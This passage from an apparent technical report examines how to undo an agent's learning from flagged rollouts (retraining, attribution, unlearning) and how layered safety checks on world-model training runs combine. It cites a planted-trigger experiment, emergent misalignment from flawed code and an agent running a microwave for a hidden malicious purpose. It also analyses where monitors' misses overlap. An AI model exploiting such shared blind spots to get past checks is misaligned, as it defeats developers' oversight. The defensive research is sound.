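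The influence on later rollouts may be small over short periods. Rege shows that with small updates, the gap between the two calculations shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Liu and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots by removing parts of the training data and retraining for two rounds with fresh rollouts. They predicted the effects of removal with and without the influence on later rollouts. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects, where 1 is perfect, were 0.192 and 0.191 for one robot and 0.218 in both cases for the other. Including later rollouts made almost no difference, but the test could have missed a modest effect with correlations this low, and two rounds give a habit little time to build up.

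### Retraining without the flagged rollouts

The most direct repair is to go back to a point before the first flagged rollout and train again, leaving out the flagged rollouts and generating new ones. Nautiyal's experiments show how well removal can work when the developer knows exactly which rollouts are responsible. Nautiyal first gave a 1.5-billion-parameter language model ten examples linking the invented word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT". Some answers containing QZXBT then received a bonus during reinforcement learning, and the software recorded which ones.

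Retraining without the boosted rollouts reduced the share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, made no difference. In the first run, the share was still about 0.65 after the boosted rollouts were removed, because the model had already learned much of the link from the ten examples, and retraining without the rollouts does not undo that.

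A developer should repeat such a comparison several times, because chance can have a large effect. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings ended with shares of 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70.

### Tracing a behaviour to its rollouts

If a test reveals a bad behaviour but no screen has flagged the rollouts behind it, the developer first has to find them. Data attribution tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Most methods compare gradients, the directions in which examples push the model's parameters. A rollout gets a high score if it pushed in the direction that makes the behaviour more likely. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduced this approach for agents that gather their own data, but considered only the most recent batch.

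Nautiyal tested whether such methods could find the rollouts that had received a bonus. When each method picked as many rollouts as had received it, between 38.3% and 42.1% of its picks were correct, compared with about 9% by chance. Picking the rollouts with the largest gradients, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well, at 38.5% to 42.2%. Among the training steps that had changed the model, every method scored within about three percentage points of chance, so the methods had identified which steps changed the model but not which rollouts taught the behaviour.

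One reason is that these tests used a single gradient for all the rollouts in a step. Scoring each rollout separately gave unstable results. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, one method scored 0.624 on answers from a saved model and 0.526 on a new set of answers from the same model. The gradient at the word QZXBT itself was more consistent, pointing in the expected direction in all three runs. Scoring short moments may therefore work better for agents than scoring whole rollouts, although Nautiyal tested only text.

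It can be easier to trace a model's habit to a reward than to individual rollouts. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare reinforcement-learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs that did not. One reward signal gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them, and OpenAI removed that signal. This kind of comparison requires stored outputs and rewards, but no gradients.

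### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen experience by adjusting the trained agent, which takes less computation than retraining. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, tried to make agents forget whole environments, such as one of several grid mazes. In one method, the agent moves randomly through the environment and is then trained to assign lower values to actions there while keeping its values elsewhere unchanged. The average number of steps the agent needed to reach its goal in the forgotten maze rose from 19.34 to 55.8, with little change in the other mazes.

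Ye and colleagues define forgetting as performing worse, which is often not what a developer wants. A robot that learned to throw knives in one kitchen should stop throwing knives but still be able to work in that kitchen. When they retrained an agent from scratch without one of its training mazes, it performed in that maze about as well as before, because it had learned general navigation skills from the others. Performing well in an environment is therefore poor evidence that an agent trained in it.

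Unlearning individual rollouts is closer to what a developer needs. *TrajDeleter* (2024) does this for agents trained on a fixed dataset, and warns that simply giving the unwanted rollouts the worst possible rewards can harm the agent's performance. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, developed a method for agents that generate their own rollouts. For each task, the agent makes several new attempts, and the algorithm adds the unwanted rollout to the group with a reward lower than any of theirs:

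r_forget = min(r₁, …, r_G) − δ

Here r₁ to r_G are the rewards of the G new attempts, and δ is a positive number. The algorithm calculates the updates for the new attempts as if the unwanted rollout were absent, and it limits how much that rollout can change the policy.

Shi and Wang tested this on a language-model agent that does simulated household tasks through text. For one type of task, the share of attempts that exactly repeated an unwanted rollout fell from 33.9% to 1.4%, while task success fell from 91.5% to 88.4%. A cruder method that reverses the usual training step cut exact repeats to 0.2%, but task success fell to 0.9%.

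Exact repeats are a weak measure, however. In one of Shi and Wang's examples, the agent completes its task but also runs a microwave for a hidden, malicious purpose. An agent that changed one harmless step and still ran the microwave would no longer count as repeating that rollout. The new attempts' similarity to the unwanted rollouts, as judged by another language model, fell only from 83.0% to 60.5%.

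Successful rollouts were also harder to unlearn. After unlearning, the agent still exactly repeated an average of nine of the 595 unwanted rollouts that had completed their task, but none of the 55 that had failed. This is a problem for removing shortcuts that exploit a world model, since the policy learned them for their high rewards.

More training on good examples can hide a habit without fully removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string. The rate was zero for a model that had never trained on the code. A developer who has repaired an agent should therefore test it again in scenes that resemble the flagged rollouts.

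## How the checks compare and combine on one training run

A developer can screen prompts, check rollouts while they run and after they finish, and audit the records, all on the same training run. The example below compares these checks. All its inputs are assumptions, not measurements:

- 10,000 prompts with 100 rollouts each, or a million rollouts
- 60 seconds per rollout at 20 frames a second, or 1,200 frames
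- 100 unwanted rollouts, 20 of them foreseeable from the prompt
- a prompt screen with 90% recall on the foreseeable cases and no recall on the rest
- a running check that examines every rollout, with 80% recall
- a finished-rollout check that examines every rollout, with 90% recall
- an audit after training that reads a random 1% of rollouts and recognizes everything unwanted in them

The run contains 1.2 billion frames, and only one rollout in 10,000 is unwanted. Watching every frame at normal speed would take 16,667 hours, or a 40-hour week for about 417 people.

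When each check is used alone, the prompt screen stops 18 unwanted rollouts on average, the running check flags 80, and the finished-rollout check flags 90. The audit includes one unwanted rollout on average.

The prompt screen's result also depends on how the foreseeable cases are spread across prompts. If each of the 20 cases comes from a different prompt, stopping 18 of them means rejecting 18 prompts, along with nearly 1,800 harmless rollouts. If all 20 come from one prompt, the screen stops all of them or none.

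| Check | What it examines | Coverage | When the verdict comes | Has the agent already learned from the content? | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen dataset (reference) | Every stored item | 100% of items | Before training | No | Anything a later policy would have generated |
| Prompt screen | The text, starting image and task | 100% of prompts, but no generated frames | Before generation | No | What the world model adds and what the agent does |
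| Running check | The frames or latent states so far | 100% of rollouts if it keeps up | During the rollout, perhaps a few frames late | No, if the developer acts before the update | Later events that change what a scene means |
| Finished-rollout check | The whole rollout | 100% of rollouts | After the rollout, before the update | No | Faults its classifier does not recognize |
| Audit after training | A sample of stored rollouts | 1% of rollouts | After training | Yes | Anything in the other 99% |

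If the developer froze the same million rollouts and ran the same 90% check on them, the check would also flag 90. A finished-rollout check therefore has the same coverage as a check on a frozen dataset, but the developer has less time to run it because a batch grows stale while it is held.

### What gets past three checks

Suppose the developer uses every check except the audit and rejects any rollout that a check flags. The prompt screen leaves 82 unwanted rollouts. If the other two checks miss rollouts independently, about 1.6 of these get through (82 × 0.2 × 0.1). If the running check misses everything that the finished-rollout check misses, about 8.2 get through (82 × 0.1).

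Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers both cases:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ · √[m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of unwanted items that each check misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the share that both checks miss is 0.02 + 0.12ρ, so about one more unwanted rollout gets through for each additional 0.1 of correlation. At these miss rates the correlation can't exceed about 0.67, at which point 8.2 unwanted rollouts get through.

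In that case, the running check catches nothing that the finished-rollout check misses. It also wouldn't save much generation time, because unwanted rollouts are rare. On a run like this, a running check is worth having mainly if it catches things the finished-rollout check doesn't, or if people are watching the worlds live.

The prompt screen also adds little to the total. Without it, 2 unwanted rollouts would get through instead of 1.6, or 10 instead of 8.2. But at the 0.04 seconds per prompt that Cao and colleagues measured, it would screen all 10,000 prompts in under seven minutes.

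Using checks together also increases the number of false alarms. If each of the two video checks independently flagged 1% of harmless rollouts by mistake, together they would flag about 19,900 of them. People could watch all of those in about 332 hours, 2% of the time needed to watch the whole run.

### How much the misses overlap

The clearest measurement of how much two checks overlap comes from image generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company generated images from prompts designed to break its policies, then recorded whether a prompt check and an image check would each have caught the violating images. In the standard mode, a grading model judged that 685 of 3,112 images broke the policies. The image check caught 598 of these (87.3%), the prompt check caught 529 (77.2%), and together they caught 658 (96.1%). Both checks missed the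 same 27 images, compared with about 20 expected if their misses were independent.

OpenAI also tested a mode in which the model reasons before it draws. In this mode, 464 of 6,944 images broke the rules. The image check caught 76.9% of them, and the two checks together caught 87.5%. Both checks missed the same 58 images, compared with about 56 expected.

The correlation between OpenAI's two checks is about 0.08 in the standard mode and 0.02 in the reasoning mode. If the two video checks in the example had a correlation of 0.08, about 2.4 unwanted rollouts would get through, close to the independent case. But one of OpenAI's checks read text and the other examined images. The running check and the finished-rollout check both examine the same video, so their misses probably overlap more.

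The overlap could be large if both checks rely on the same vision-language model, or if the world model's latent states omit detail that both need. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that shared representations and data can make several parts of a system fail together. Using models from different companies may not solve this, because their errors are also correlated, according to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of programs written by 12 language models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

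Giving each check different material to examine may help more. OpenAI checks prompts, frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions for its video generator, Sora 2. A developer using Genie 4, which generates speech, would need something similar, because a check that examines only frames will miss a spoken threat.

A developer can also measure directly how much the checks' misses overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards for language models and found that estimates based on each safeguard alone understated how much the complete system let through. In the example, the developer could run both video checks on 500 rollouts known to be unwanted. About 10 would get past both if the misses were independent, and about 50 if they overlapped completely, so the test would easily distinguish the two cases.

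### Measured gains from several stages

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-generation safety system from Alibaba. The system screens the prompt, alters the internal representation of risky prompts to make the result safer, and checks an estimate of the final latent state about halfway through generation. In tests on five image generators, 44% to 57% of requests ended safely with no safeguards, compared with 97.9% to 98.8% with InGuard.

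A conventional pair of checks, one on the prompt and one on the finished image, scored almost as high, at 97.0% to 98.8%. These scores count a blocked request as safe, so blocking everything would score 100%. InGuard had a clearer advantage on harmless requests, blocking or altering 2.6% to 4.5% of them, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the conventional pair. It also skipped at least half of the generation steps for any image it stopped midway. The comparison does not show how much each part contributed.

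Checks can also depend on each other, in which case multiplying their miss rates can give the wrong combined rate. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, worked with a robot model that predicts both video and actions. They had it generate rollouts of old tasks and train on them so that it wouldn't forget those tasks while learning new ones.

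Two checks screened the finished rollouts. In the first, a vision-language model found the point where the task was complete, cut everything after it, and discarded rollouts that never completed the task. The second ran the generated actions in a simulator containing only the robot, compared the robot's motion with the video, and kept the rollouts where the two matched best.

On one set of ten simulated tasks, the average success rate was 76.1% with neither check, 80.8% with only the cut and 70.8% with only the motion check. With both, it was 94.0%, the same as when the model trained again on real recordings. The result without checks varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 8.7 points), so the drop to 70.8% may be chance, but the gain from using both is much larger. A developer who tested only the motion check might have discarded it. These checks removed faulty rollouts,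 not prohibited content.

Checks for faults can reject most of what a world model generates. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied two filters to 3,000 imagined rollouts of a robot emptying a bin, one for progress on the task and one for whether the video matched the actions. The filters kept 553 rollouts from the team's own world model and 452 from Ctrl-World. After two rounds of training, the policy's success rate rose from 52% to 65% with the team's model and to 57% with Ctrl-World. Both models used the same filters, so the gap is evidence that the team's world model is better, but it does not show how much the filters helped.

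### When one check decides what the next one examines

In the example, either video check can reject a rollout on its own. In two-stage screening, a fast check chooses what a slower one examines. If the finished-rollout check examined only rollouts the running check had flagged, and a rollout were rejected only when both flagged it, the two would catch 82 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 59, unwanted rollouts. About 23 would get through instead of 1.6. There would also be fewer false alarms, because both checks would have to wrongly flag the same rollout.

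TikTok uses this arrangement to moderate videos. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that compares each new video with known high-risk examples, clears 97.5% of the videos, and sends the rest to a larger model. This costs 1.5% as much as running the larger model on everything. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos on average, and its precision improved. However, the team drew its offline test videos from those the small model had sent to the larger one, so the larger model's scores leave out any violations the small model had wrongly cleared.

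Improving the fast check can therefore raise the whole system's recall. *UNIVID* (2026) reports that another video moderation system caught 11.5% more violations with a better first-stage filter, though its precision fell slightly.

In reinforcement learning, a miss by the fast check can also distort the reward. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a filter that compares frames with images of success while a rollout runs. A vision-language model judges only the rollouts with frames similar enough to those images, and all the others get a success reward of zero. This avoids many unnecessary calls to the model early in training, when most attempts fail. But if the filter misses a real success, the agent gets the same success reward as if it had failed.

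### When the ranking changes

In the example, the finished-rollout check catches the most unwanted rollouts, followed by the running check, the prompt screen and the audit. To beat the running check, the prompt screen would have to catch more than 80 of the 100 unwanted rollouts, which requires at least 89 of them to be foreseeable. It could match the finished-rollout check only if all 100 were foreseeable.

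OpenAI's results suggest that this is unlikely even when prompts contain harmful requests. On the same prompts, its prompt check caught 77.2% of the bad images in the standard mode and 47.8% in the reasoning mode. OpenAI says the reasoning model turns many bad requests into safe images. This probably removes some of the most obvious cases, leaving bad images that are harder to predict from the prompt. Training prompts rarely contain harmful requests, so the example's figure of 18% is probably more realistic for an agent. It is also close to the 22% of requests that Cao and colleagues' filter blocked when the harm was not named.

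Fewer cases would still get past the combined checks if a larger share were foreseeable. If 50 of the 100 were foreseeable, about 1.1 would get past all three checks if their misses were independent, or 5.5 if their misses overlapped completely.

The running check's rank is more likely to change. It would overtake the finished-rollout check if its recall rose above 90%, but then the developer could run the same classifier again at the end, on the whole rollout. It would fall behind the prompt screen if its recall dropped below 18%, which could happen if the developer had too few chips to check every rollout. With 80% recall on the rollouts it examines, a running check that covers only a fifth of them flags 16, two fewer than the prompt screen stops.

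Improving the running check helps less the more its misses overlap with those of the finished-rollout check. If the two checks miss rollouts independently, raising the running check's recall from 50% to 90% cuts the number of unwanted rollouts that get through from 4.1 to 0.8. If the running check misses every unwanted rollout that the finished-rollout check misses, 8.2 get through at either recall, so the developer should improve the finished-rollout check instead.
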